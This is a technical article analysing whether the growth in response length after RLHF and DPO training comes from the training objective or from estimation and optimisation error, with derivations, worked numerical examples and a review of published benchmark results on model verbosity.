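# Length Bias in Preference-Trained Language Models: Objective or Estimation Error?

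## Preference training and the several meanings of length bias

Researchers use "length bias" loosely for two related tendencies. Models often write longer answers after preference training, and the people and programs that judge answers often favour the longer of two. In preference training, developers adjust a model according to which of two answers somebody liked better. The best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). The objective of these methods might favour longer answers, or the extra length might come from errors in the training process.

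### From comparisons to a reward

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text and then, usually, on examples of good answers. This produces the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which can already answer questions and already tends toward certain response lengths.

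*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives an early and plain account of training on comparisons. The researchers took Reddit posts, gathered summaries of each post from several sources, including the model in training, and asked people to pick the better of two. They then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the log odds that labellers would prefer a given summary. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score, to train the first model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. Developers of chat assistants follow the same steps with general requests instead of Reddit posts, and sometimes use another AI model as the labeller.

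Labels of this sort carry information only about how often one response beats another. Let $p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ be the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as a response to $x$. This function is the true preference classifier. It gives probabilities because people disagree with each other and sometimes give inconsistent answers themselves. Developers estimate this function by fitting a model to a finite set of labels, and the estimate is the learned preference classifier.

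Most methods add an assumption, the Bradley-Terry model. It holds that each response has a single hidden score, the reward $r(x, y)$, and that preferences depend only on the difference between two scores. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$, a labeller prefers $y_1$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so only differences between rewards for the same prompt matter. The assumption rules out some patterns of preference, such as circular ones in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

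The rest of the mathematics uses an invented example. Suppose a model can give only two answers to the prompt "What is the largest planet in our solar system?", either "Jupiter" or "Jupiter, a gas giant roughly eleven times as wide as Earth", and 60% of labellers prefer the longer one. The reward gap is then $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$. Since only the gap matters, we can set the short answer's reward to 0 and the long answer's to 0.405.

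### The RLHF objective

A high reward is not the only aim of RLHF. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it, the method looks for the model $\pi_\theta$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

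The first term is the expected reward: the average of the learned reward $r_\phi$ over prompts $x$ from a data set $\mathcal{D}$ and over responses $y$ that the model in training writes itself. The subscripts $\theta$ and $\phi$ stand for the adjustable numbers inside the two networks. The second term is a penalty for departing from the starting model. Its measure of departure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

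$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

which is zero when the two models agree on every response. It grows as the trained model shifts probability onto responses that were rare under the starting model. The number $\beta$ sets the price of each unit of divergence, so a smaller $\beta$ allows larger departures. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for having the penalty at all. A reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, and without a restraint the trained model could collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

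Suppose the starting model answers "Jupiter" 80% of the time and gives the longer answer 20% of the time, and training moves this to 50% each. Expected reward rises from 0.081 to 0.203, and the KL divergence from the starting model is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.2) \approx 0.223$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is only 0.022, so the objective rises from 0.081 to 0.180. At $\beta = 1$, with the same labellers, the penalty is 0.223 and the objective falls from 0.081 to −0.020. The target distribution is the distribution over responses that maximizes the objective for a given starting model, reward and $\beta$.

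### The DPO loss

RLHF in this form needs a separate reward model and a reinforcement learning phase, and Rafailov and colleagues describe the combination as complex and often unstable. Their alternative rests on an algebraic fact. The target distribution for a reward determines that reward, up to a constant for each prompt, so a language model can double as its own reward model. The implicit reward of a response is

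$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

It is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. Substituting it into the Bradley-Terry model yields the DPO loss, which training tries to make small. For a single labelled pair the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

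Here $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred (the winner) and $y_l$ is the one the labeller rejected (the loser). The full loss is the average of this quantity over $\mathcal{D}$, which is now a fixed collection of labelled pairs. In its basic form, DPO uses no new responses from the model during training, which is a large practical difference from RLHF. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) points out, the KL penalty enters only implicitly, through the starting model's probability in each implicit reward.

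In the planet example, the two models are identical before training, so both implicit rewards are zero and the learned classifier gives each answer a 50% chance of winning. The loss on any pair is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.693$. After the move to 50% each, again with $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit reward is $0.1 \times \ln(0.5/0.8) \approx -0.047$ for the short answer and $0.1 \times \ln(0.5/0.2) \approx 0.092$ for the long one. The gap of 0.139 corresponds to a 53.5% chance that the long answer wins. The loss falls to 0.626 on pairs where the labeller chose the long answer and rises to 0.765 on pairs where the labeller chose the short one. Since 60% of labels favour the long answer, the average loss is 0.682, slightly below 0.693. The lowest possible average is 0.673, reached when the learned classifier gives the long answer exactly a 60% chance of winning. Putting more probability on the long answer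 beyond that point increases the average loss.

So DPO is an exercise in fitting the preference classifier, and with unlimited data and a perfect fit it has a definite stopping point.

### More length than the labels seem to warrant

Models tend to write more after either procedure. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) lists half a dozen earlier papers that had noticed this in RLHF and had mostly dismissed it as an artefact of PPO (proximal policy optimization), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports that the increase far exceeds the difference in length between preferred and rejected answers in the training data. It is natural to expect a method that learns from comparisons to end up near the lengths people chose, but whether that expectation is right is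 part of what needs settling.

Both of those papers studied small models that are now old, but newer models are still verbose. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, January 2026) tested 76 chat models on 304 prompts that need only a very short reply, and counted the characters each model wrote beyond a minimal sufficient answer. The tersest was GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023. It typically exceeded that minimum by about 23 characters, and the tenth tersest by about 90. Among the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones were slightly wordier (a correlation of 0.21, with a lot of scatter). When given the question about the largest planet, GPT-3.5-turbo replied with one word, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-v3.2 added correct but unrequested diameters and comparisons of mass.

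A wider trend points the same way. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that average output length on benchmark questions was growing about 2.2-fold a year, and about 5-fold for reasoning models, which write out working before they answer. This trend is harder to interpret, because some of the growth may have nothing to do with anyone's preferences among answers.

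Evidence from late 2026 is more mixed. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test with simulated users, five OpenAI models had median first replies of 43 to 57 words, compared with 69 to 178 words for 13 models from other developers. OpenAI's *prompt guidance* for GPT-6.2 Astra describes the model's writing as "more concise and direct by default" and suggests revisiting old instructions to be brief (covered in Southern, *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, November 18, 2026).

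Shorter answers are not always easier to read. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) found that recent models overuse several constructions that slow human readers down, and that fine-tuning a model under a length penalty pushed its language further from human usage. Preference labels are therefore only one of several pressures on the length of a current model's answers, and some of those pressures are towards compression.

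### Length growth, length preference and excess length

Researchers use "length bias" both for what a model does and for what a judge prefers. Liu and colleagues classify it as a property of trained models, whereas Borisov and colleagues define it as systematically favouring longer outputs even when the additional text does not help. Much of the confusion about causes starts with this double meaning, and using separate terms helps.

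*Length growth* is the increase in average response length from the starting model to the trained model, whatever its cause. In the planet example, the short answer has one word and the long one has eleven, so moving from an 80/20 split between short and long answers to an even one raises the average from 3 words to 6. We can measure length growth by counting words, but the count doesn't show whether the responses improved.

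A *length preference* is a tendency of a labeller to favour longer responses, or of a reward to be higher for them. For example, a teacher may give longer essays higher marks. This is reasonable if the longer essays contain better arguments. The preference is spurious if it remains between essays of equal quality.

A reward model's preference for length can differ from that of the labellers whose choices it was trained on. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) altered responses in one respect at a time, such as length, structure or jargon, and compared human choices between the versions with those of reward models and AI judges. Both kinds of model differed systematically from the humans, and the AI judges differed most on length and vagueness. A strong length preference in a reward model is therefore weak evidence that the labellers' own preference is equally strong.

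*Excess length* is length growth beyond what the target distribution under the true preference classifier would show. Suppose a student goes from writing 400 words to writing 600, but would have settled at 500 if they had known the teacher's taste exactly and been just as attached to old habits. The student's writing has grown by 200 words, and 100 of those are excess. Excess is much harder to measure than growth because nobody observes the 500 directly.

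These quantities can differ. If labellers have a spurious preference for length, a perfectly trained model will write longer answers to suit them, which is growth but not excess. If labellers are indifferent to length but the reward model favours it, any growth caused by that error is excess. Borisov and colleagues use "excess length" differently, to mean the characters beyond a minimal sufficient answer. Their definition involves neither a starting model nor anyone's preferences, so a model could score badly on their benchmark and still write exactly as its labellers want.

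Growth in length does not by itself prove a fault, because a longer answer may be a better one. Singhal and colleagues accept that length may be a legitimate thing to optimise, since longer answers can contain more information. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on legal research questions, shows how hard it is to judge from the answers alone whether extra length is useful. The expert reference answers average 536 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320, and only one model, GPT-5.4-mini, wrote less than the experts. A reading of the publicly released answers suggested that most of the additional text was headings, background and undisputed points. Yet models that wrote longer answers also tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of about 0.7). The paper attributes this to underlying capability, since GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with only about 990 words.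 That explanation seems likelier, but a comparison across models cannot show what any one model would lose by writing shorter answers.

Length growth could have several causes. The objective might favour longer responses even under perfect optimisation. The starting model might already give long responses enough probability for training to build on. Labellers might truly prefer longer responses, for good or bad reasons. Estimation error, the gap between the learned and the true preference classifier, might overstate how much labellers value length. This error could come from limited data, limited coverage of possible responses or the wrong form of model. Optimisation error, the gap between the trained model and the target distribution of the reward that guided its training, might make responses longer than that reward justifies. By definition, excess length can come only from estimation error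 or optimisation error.

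## How long responses would be under perfect optimisation

Excess length is growth beyond what the target distribution would show, so measuring it requires knowing that distribution. A few lines of algebra give an exact formula for the target.

### Deriving the target distribution

Take a single prompt, so that $x$ can be left out of the notation. The RLHF objective for a model $\pi$ is then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

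Both sums run over all responses with the same weights $\pi(y)$, so they combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Call its actual sum $Z$ and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

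Substituting $\pi^*$ back in gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big]$$

The first term is the same for every model. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so $\pi^*$ is the one distribution that maximises the objective. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) give essentially this derivation in *Preference learning made easy*. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, credit the result partly to work by Peters and Schaal from 2007.

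Perfect optimisation multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. In the planet example with $\beta = 0.1$, the short answer keeps its weight of 0.8, while the long answer's weight of 0.2 grows by a factor of $1.5^{10} \approx 57.7$. After rescaling, the long answer has 93.5% of the probability and the average length is about 10.4 words, up from 3. The objective reaches 0.251, compared with 0.180 for the even split. The small $\beta$ has turned a 60% preference into near-certainty, an effect that a later section examines.

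Adding a constant to every reward changes $Z$ but not $\pi^*$, while multiplying every reward by a constant does change $\pi^*$. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, doubling all rewards is equivalent to halving $\beta$, so two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can still have different optimal policies. A reward model's accuracy at predicting which response is preferred therefore doesn't determine how long responses would be under $\pi^*$.

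### Why DPO has the same target

Taking logarithms of the target formula and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the target:

$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z$$

When we subtract one response's reward from another's, $Z$ cancels, so we don't need to estimate it. $Z$ is very hard to estimate by sampling because it is a sum over every possible response. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate that with normally distributed rewards and $\beta = 0.1$, a usable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples from the starting model.

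DPO needs only the differences between rewards. The average loss on a pair is lowest when the learned classifier matches the labellers' true probability of preferring one response to the other. If it matches on every pair, the differences between implicit rewards equal the differences between true rewards. The trained model's probabilities are then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, and since they have to sum to 1, the trained model is $\pi^*$.

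This argument rests on several conditions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with finite rewards. If labellers are unanimous about a pair, the loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows, and there is no optimum to reach.
- There are enough labels for the observed frequencies to match the true preference classifier.
- The comparisons link every response to every other, directly or through a chain. Real data sets never meet this condition, and Park and colleagues connect DPO's length growth to responses outside the data.
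- The network can represent $\pi^*$.

RLHF's reward model needs similar conditions to recover the true reward, and RLHF also needs a reinforcement learning algorithm that reaches the optimum. One advantage of RLHF over DPO is that its objective has a single best distribution for any learned reward, even a wrong one, because its penalty applies to whatever the model writes during training. The DPO loss has many equally good solutions when some responses never appear in a comparison.

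Methods with the same optimum can still behave differently before they reach it. Zhang and Ranganath prove that one model can have a lower DPO loss than another and yet a lower win rate, meaning that labellers would choose its answers less often. The following results about length apply to both methods, but only at the optimum.

### From responses to lengths

To get the distribution of lengths, add up the target probabilities of all responses with the same number of tokens $\ell$. Dividing and multiplying by the starting model's total probability for that length gives

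$$\pi^*(L = \ell) = \frac{1}{Z}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(L = \ell)\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid L = \ell\right]$$

The share of 200-token answers in the target thus depends on how often the starting model writes 200-token answers and on the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among them. There is no separate term in $\ell$. If every response had the same reward, the target would be identical to the starting model at any $\beta$.

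The log probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and the objective depends only on the total, not on the number of tokens. Suppose training makes a response $e^4$ times as likely. Its log ratio to the starting model is then 4, which is an average increase of 0.4 per token for a 10-token response and 0.04 for a 100-token response. Both responses contribute to the KL penalty in the same way.

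Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general result about shifts of this kind. Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs, but the theorem covers any bounded property of a response. Length qualifies, since models stop at some maximum number of tokens. In the notation used here,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[L] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[L] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(L,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)$$

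Average length rises exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that the starting model's longer-than-average responses tend to have above-average values of $e^{r/\beta}$.

### How average length changes as the penalty weakens

A related identity describes the movement step by step. Let $t = 1/\beta$. At $t = 0$ the penalty is so heavy that the model can't move, and larger values allow larger departures. The target at each stage is $\pi_t(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{t r(y)}/Z(t)$, and differentiating its logarithm gives

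$$\frac{d \ln \pi_t(y)}{dt} = r(y) - \frac{d \ln Z(t)}{dt} = r(y) - \mathbb{E}_t[r]$$

The last step holds because the derivative of $\ln Z$ is the average reward under the current target. Responses that score above the current average gain probability and the rest lose it. Multiplying each response's change in probability by its length and adding up gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_t[L]}{dt} = \sum_y L(y)\,\pi_t(y)\,\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_t[r]\big) = \text{Cov}_t(L, r)$$

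As the penalty weakens, average length changes at a rate equal to the covariance of length and reward under the current target. The total change is the integral of this covariance from $t = 0$ to $t = 1/\beta$. When the penalty is heavy, the total is roughly $\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(L, r)/\beta$, which matches a first-order result from Shapira and colleagues.

In the planet example, the starting covariance is $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 10 \times 0.405 \approx 0.65$, so the approximation predicts 0.65 words of growth at $\beta = 1$. The exact formula gives 0.73.

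The relevant covariance is between length and score among responses to the same prompt. A correlation pooled over many prompts can be misleading. For example, requests for essays might draw long answers with high scores, while factual questions draw short answers with low scores. The pooled correlation would then be positive even if length made no difference to the score within any prompt, in which case perfect optimisation would not make responses longer. Scores for different prompts also aren't comparable, because preference labels determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt.

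### The only sources of growth at the optimum

The target formula depends on the starting model, the reward and $\beta$, which controls how strongly rewards count and has no effect if all rewards are equal. Under the Bradley-Terry model, rewards carry the same information as the preference classifier. Perfect optimisation can therefore lengthen responses only through the starting model and the preference classifier.

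Growth in length is measured from the starting model, so that model can't produce growth alone, but it affects how much growth a reward can produce. If the starting model never writes answers longer than 100 tokens, no reward will make the target do so. A reward can increase length much more when long answers are common and vary in quality.

Shapira and colleagues come close to this claim in their own setting, writing that "optimization pressure can amplify but does not create these biases". Their theorem covers any bounded property, so the point extends easily to length. Zhang and Ranganath derive the targets of several training methods but mention length only when citing earlier work.

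A training algorithm can be sensitive to length along the way and still reach an optimum that contains no length term. Two claims about DPO that appear to conflict with such an optimum are therefore compatible with it, since both describe how training moves the model. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) proposes that DPO has a hidden dependence on response length in addition to any bias in the data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) repeats a common argument that DPO's updates encourage verbosity whenever preferred responses are systematically longer. Whether real training gets near the optimum is a separate question.

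Matrenok and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from training models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with four methods. DPO and its variant SimPO, which divides a response's log probability by its length, used preferences derived from a reward model's scores. REBEL and the team's own method, QRPO, used the scores directly. Only DPO and SimPO produced strongly length-biased models. SimPO reduced absolute length, so this bias can't simply be growth in length. REBEL fits the same closed-form solution as DPO, so if that solution were inherently biased towards length, REBEL should have shown the bias too. The result suggests that the bias comes from information lost when scores are converted to preferences, although the methods also differ in other ways.

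### When long answers win exactly half the time

The target's average length can differ from the starting model's even if labellers choose long answers over short ones exactly half the time, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose half of the starting model's answers are short (100 tokens) and half are long (200 tokens). All short answers have reward 0. Half of the long answers are good (reward +1) and half are bad (reward −1). Good long answers beat short ones 73% of the time and bad long answers beat them 27% of the time, so long answers win exactly half of these comparisons. The target distributions are as follows.

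| Distribution | Short | Long, good | Long, bad | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 25% | 25% | 150 tokens |
| Target at β = 1 | 39% | 53% | 7% | 161 tokens |
| Target at β = 0.5 | 21% | 78% | 1% | 179 tokens |

At $\beta = 0.5$, the target distribution puts 79% of its probability on long answers. This is because exponential weighting can add far more probability to good long answers than it takes from bad ones, which can lose only what they started with. A reward of +1 multiplies an answer's weight by $e^2 \approx 7.39$, and a reward of −1 multiplies it by about 0.14. The average multiplier is 3.76 for long answers and 1 for short ones.

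The covariance identity describes the same process over time. At the start, length and reward have zero covariance. As the penalty weakens, the bad long answers disappear first and the long answers that remain are mostly good, so the covariance becomes positive. By $\beta = 0.5$, average length is rising by 16 tokens per unit of $1/\beta$.

Selecting the best of several answers has a similar effect. The answer with the highest reward is long 50% of the time when two are drawn from this starting model, and 69% of the time when four are drawn. A group whose rewards vary more supplies more of the highest-reward answers, even when its average reward is no higher.

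The effect can be large when $\beta$ is small. If the rewards at each length were normally distributed with mean $\mu_\ell$ and variance $\sigma_\ell^2$, the average multiplier would be

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid L = \ell\right] = \exp\!\left(\frac{\mu_\ell}{\beta} + \frac{\sigma_\ell^2}{2\beta^2}\right)$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, raising the mean reward at some length by 0.1 would multiply that length's share (before rescaling) by about 2.7, while raising the variance by 0.1 would multiply it by about 148. The 148 shouldn't be taken literally, because real rewards don't follow a normal distribution far into the tail, but it illustrates how differences in spread can outweigh differences in average. Shapira and colleagues similarly point out that, for sycophancy, a few rare answers with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction of the shift. They also present measured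 reward scores whose distributions are skewed differently across the groups they compare, so this is possible with real rewards too.

If reward varied more among short answers instead, the same calculation would lower the mean length from 150 tokens to 121, so it does not inherently favour long answers. Reward could plausibly vary more among long answers, which have more room for both useful detail and mistakes, or among short ones, since a one-word answer to a factual question is often either right or wrong. Finding out which pattern is more common would require measuring reward at each length for each prompt.

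### Targets of other training methods

The size of this effect depends on how a method turns preferences into weights, and Zhang and Ranganath compare several methods. Let $W(y)$ be the probability that response $y$ beats a random response from the starting model. The simplest method they consider is fine-tuning on preferred samples, which draws two responses from the starting model, keeps the one the labeller prefers, and trains the model to imitate it. The method's target therefore gives $y$ probability $2\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,W(y)$. This target has no $\beta$ and at most doubles the probability of any response.

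A second alternative keeps the KL penalty but maximises the win rate $W(y)$ directly, which weights each response $y$ by $e^{W(y)/\beta}$. RLHF and DPO use the average log odds of winning in place of $W(y)$. Their targets are sharper because log odds, unlike win rates, have no upper limit.

Zhang and Ranganath illustrate this with three responses whose starting probabilities are in the ratio 4:3:2. Labellers prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 70% of the time and A to C 78% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ where it applies, the target probability of A is 98% for RLHF and DPO, 74% for penalised win rate and 53% for fine-tuning on preferred samples. (The starting probabilities in the paper add up to 0.9. Rescaling them to 1 changes the first two figures to 99% and 76%.)

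In the case with variable long answers, fine-tuning on preferred samples would leave the average length at exactly 150 tokens. Pairs of equal length can't change the share of long answers, and each length wins half of the mixed pairs, so average neutrality is enough to keep the average length unchanged under this method. Optimising penalised win rate at $\beta = 0.5$ would raise the share of long answers only to 52%, though a smaller $\beta$ would raise it further.

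The stability comes with a lower win rate. Against the starting model, the target of fine-tuning on preferred samples would win 54% of comparisons, and the RLHF and DPO target at $\beta = 0.5$ would win 66%. Much of that difference comes from replacing short answers with good long ones.

### Whether this growth is a bias

The 29 extra tokens in the invented case are length growth but not excess length, because they are part of the target under the true preference classifier. The labellers also have no spurious length preference, since they are indifferent between any two answers with the same reward, regardless of length.

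Lamparth and colleagues use a stricter test, which counts a feature of a response as spurious if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other features are known. Length is spurious by this test in the invented case, because the average reward is 0 at both lengths, yet responses under the target still get longer. An increase in a spurious feature therefore doesn't show that the reward favours that feature.

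In this case, preventing the growth in length would require a reward that is biased against long answers. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction to a reward that stops an unwanted behaviour from increasing. Here, that correction is a flat deduction of 0.66 from every long answer. It would hold the mean length at 150 tokens, but the average true reward would be 0.48 instead of 0.76. The corrected reward would also imply that long answers win only 37% of comparisons with short ones, when labellers actually choose them half the time.

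It is reasonable to complain that longer answers take more time to read and cost more to produce, but the problem would lie in the labels. If labellers took reading time into account, long answers would have lower rewards and the optimum would contain fewer of them. Perfect optimisation would not correct for reading time if labellers ignored it, perhaps because they were paid to compare answers and had no use for the answers themselves.

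Suppose instead that all the answers, long and short, are equally good, and that a reward model wrongly gives half of the long ones +1 and the other half −1. The true target stays at 150 tokens, while the learned target at $\beta = 0.5$ is again 179. All 29 extra tokens are now caused by estimation error, even though the errors average to zero. A developer who checked only whether the reward model favoured long answers on average would find nothing wrong. To detect the problem, the developer would have to compare long answers with one another and check whether people agreed with the reward model's rankings.

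## How the starting model's length habits pass into the trained model

A model that writes long answers after preference training may have already done so before it. Perfect optimisation only reweights the starting model's responses by reward, so the starting model's length habits persist wherever reward doesn't vary with length.

### When reward is unrelated to length

Suppose a starting model writes long answers 70% of the time, and rewards have the same distribution among its long and short answers. The average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is then the same for both lengths and cancels in the rescaling. The target therefore also gives long answers a 70% probability, at any $\beta$.

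The answers can still improve a great deal. If half of the answers at each length have reward +1 and half have −1, the target at $\beta = 0.5$ raises the share of good answers from 50% to 98% without changing the lengths. Users might well find the trained model verbose even though its length growth would be zero.

The target can't include responses that the starting model never produces. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* that a model that assigns any probability to such a response has infinite KL divergence from the starting model.

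Language models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the obstacle is usually that the response is very unlikely. Suppose the starting model gives an answer once in a million times, and every other answer has reward 0. For the target to give this answer 50% of the time, its reward must be $\beta \ln 10^6 \approx 13.8\beta$. Labellers would have to prefer it to the alternatives 999,999 times in a million if $\beta = 1$, but only 80% of the time if $\beta = 0.1$.

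Under the formula, very rare lengths can become common when $\beta$ is small, but this may not happen in real training. RLHF learns only from responses that the model samples, and a thousand samples from this starting model would miss the answer 99.9% of the time. Shu and colleagues prove a related result for training on stored samples: extra passes over the same samples can't make up for a response that is missing from them.

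### When good answers tend to be long

Training on a reward that ignores length can still change the length of a model's answers, if the starting model's good answers differ in length from its bad ones. Suppose labellers care only about correctness, so correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0. Two hypothetical models each write short answers (100 tokens) half the time and long answers (200 tokens) half the time. Model A gets 60% of its long answers right and 40% of its short ones. Model B does the reverse.

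| Mean length | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 150 tokens | 150 tokens |
| Target at β = 0.5 | 158 tokens | 142 tokens |
| Limit as β approaches 0 | 160 tokens | 140 tokens |

Training on the same labellers' preferences lengthens one model's answers and shortens the other's. None of model A's added length is excess length. As $\beta$ shrinks, the target concentrates on correct answers, so its average length approaches that of the starting model's correct answers. A developer could estimate this limit before training by sampling several answers to each prompt and comparing the lengths of the correct ones with the rest.

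*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) provides the closest published evidence. It compares twelve preference-training methods from two starting models on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The first model had been trained only on example answers, and its responses averaged 1,254 tokens. The second was a finished chat model whose responses averaged 580. With ten of the twelve methods, the first model still gave longer answers than the second after training. One method, RRHF, lengthened the first model's answers to 1,506 tokens and shortened the second's to 506. DPO shortened both, to 921 and 533, so preference training doesn't always make answers longer. These results fit the theory but don't isolate the effect, because the starting models differ in many ways besides length and the preferences were not designed to be neutral about length.

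### When each round starts from the last

Developers often run DPO in several rounds, each time sampling new answers from the trained model, labelling them, and training again with that model as the new starting model. The penalty then applies only to the change made in each round, not to the total distance from the original model.

With exact optimisation and the same reward $r$ in every round, each round multiplies a response's weight by another $e^{r/\beta}$. After $K$ rounds,

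$$\pi_K(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{K r(y)/\beta}$$

This is the target of a single round at $\beta/K$, so three rounds at $\beta = 0.3$ have the same target distribution as one round at $\beta = 0.1$. Shu and colleagues derive this equivalence, as does *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026).

In the planet example, where 60% of labellers prefer the eleven-word answer, three rounds at $\beta = 0.3$ give the following results.

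| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of long answers, new starting model each round | 20% | 49.1% | 78.9% | 93.5% |
| Mean length in words | 3.0 | 5.9 | 8.9 | 10.4 |
| Share of long answers, original starting model kept | 20% | 49.1% | 49.1% | 49.1% |

The last row follows from a distinction in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024). If developers keep the original model as the reference, they are optimizing for the best model near the original in every round, but if they update the reference, the changes from each round accumulate.

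Small length preferences can build up in this way. If labellers chose the long answer only 52% of the time, three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ would still raise its share from 20% to 73%. When rewards differ between rounds, the exponent contains the sum of the rewards, so an error that favours length in every round compounds, while errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

Lowering $\beta$ is equivalent to updating the reference only at the optimum. Ackermann and colleagues tested whether a smaller $\beta$ could replace these updates when training a model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. No value of $\beta$ matched the summary quality that the updates achieved. They argue that the updates steer training towards regions where the reward model is more accurate. Shu and colleagues point out that over several rounds, unlike in a single round, good responses become more common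 in later samples. By the same logic, repeated training might get closer to a target that favours long responses than a single round would.

### Lengths over successive rounds

In most published runs of iterative DPO, answers get longer from round to round. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) started from a 7-billion-parameter chat model and produced Storm-7B. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests, the average answer grew from 1,376 characters to 2,058 in the first round and to about 5,600 by the third. Adding a length penalty from the second round kept the average near 2,000.

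Response length grew more slowly in the iterative DPO runs reported in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) and *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024). Both papers also list results for Self-Rewarding 70B, a larger model that judged its own answers.

| Average characters on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
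| Storm-7B's base model, no length penalty | 2,058 | – | about 5,600 |
| Storm-7B, penalty from round 2 | 2,058 | 1,938 | 2,045 |
| Self-Rewarding 70B | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Iterative DPO in *Self-Play Preference Optimization* | 1,723 | 2,028 | 2,189 |
| Iterative DPO in *Accelerated Preference Optimization* | 2,369 | 2,529 | 2,736 |

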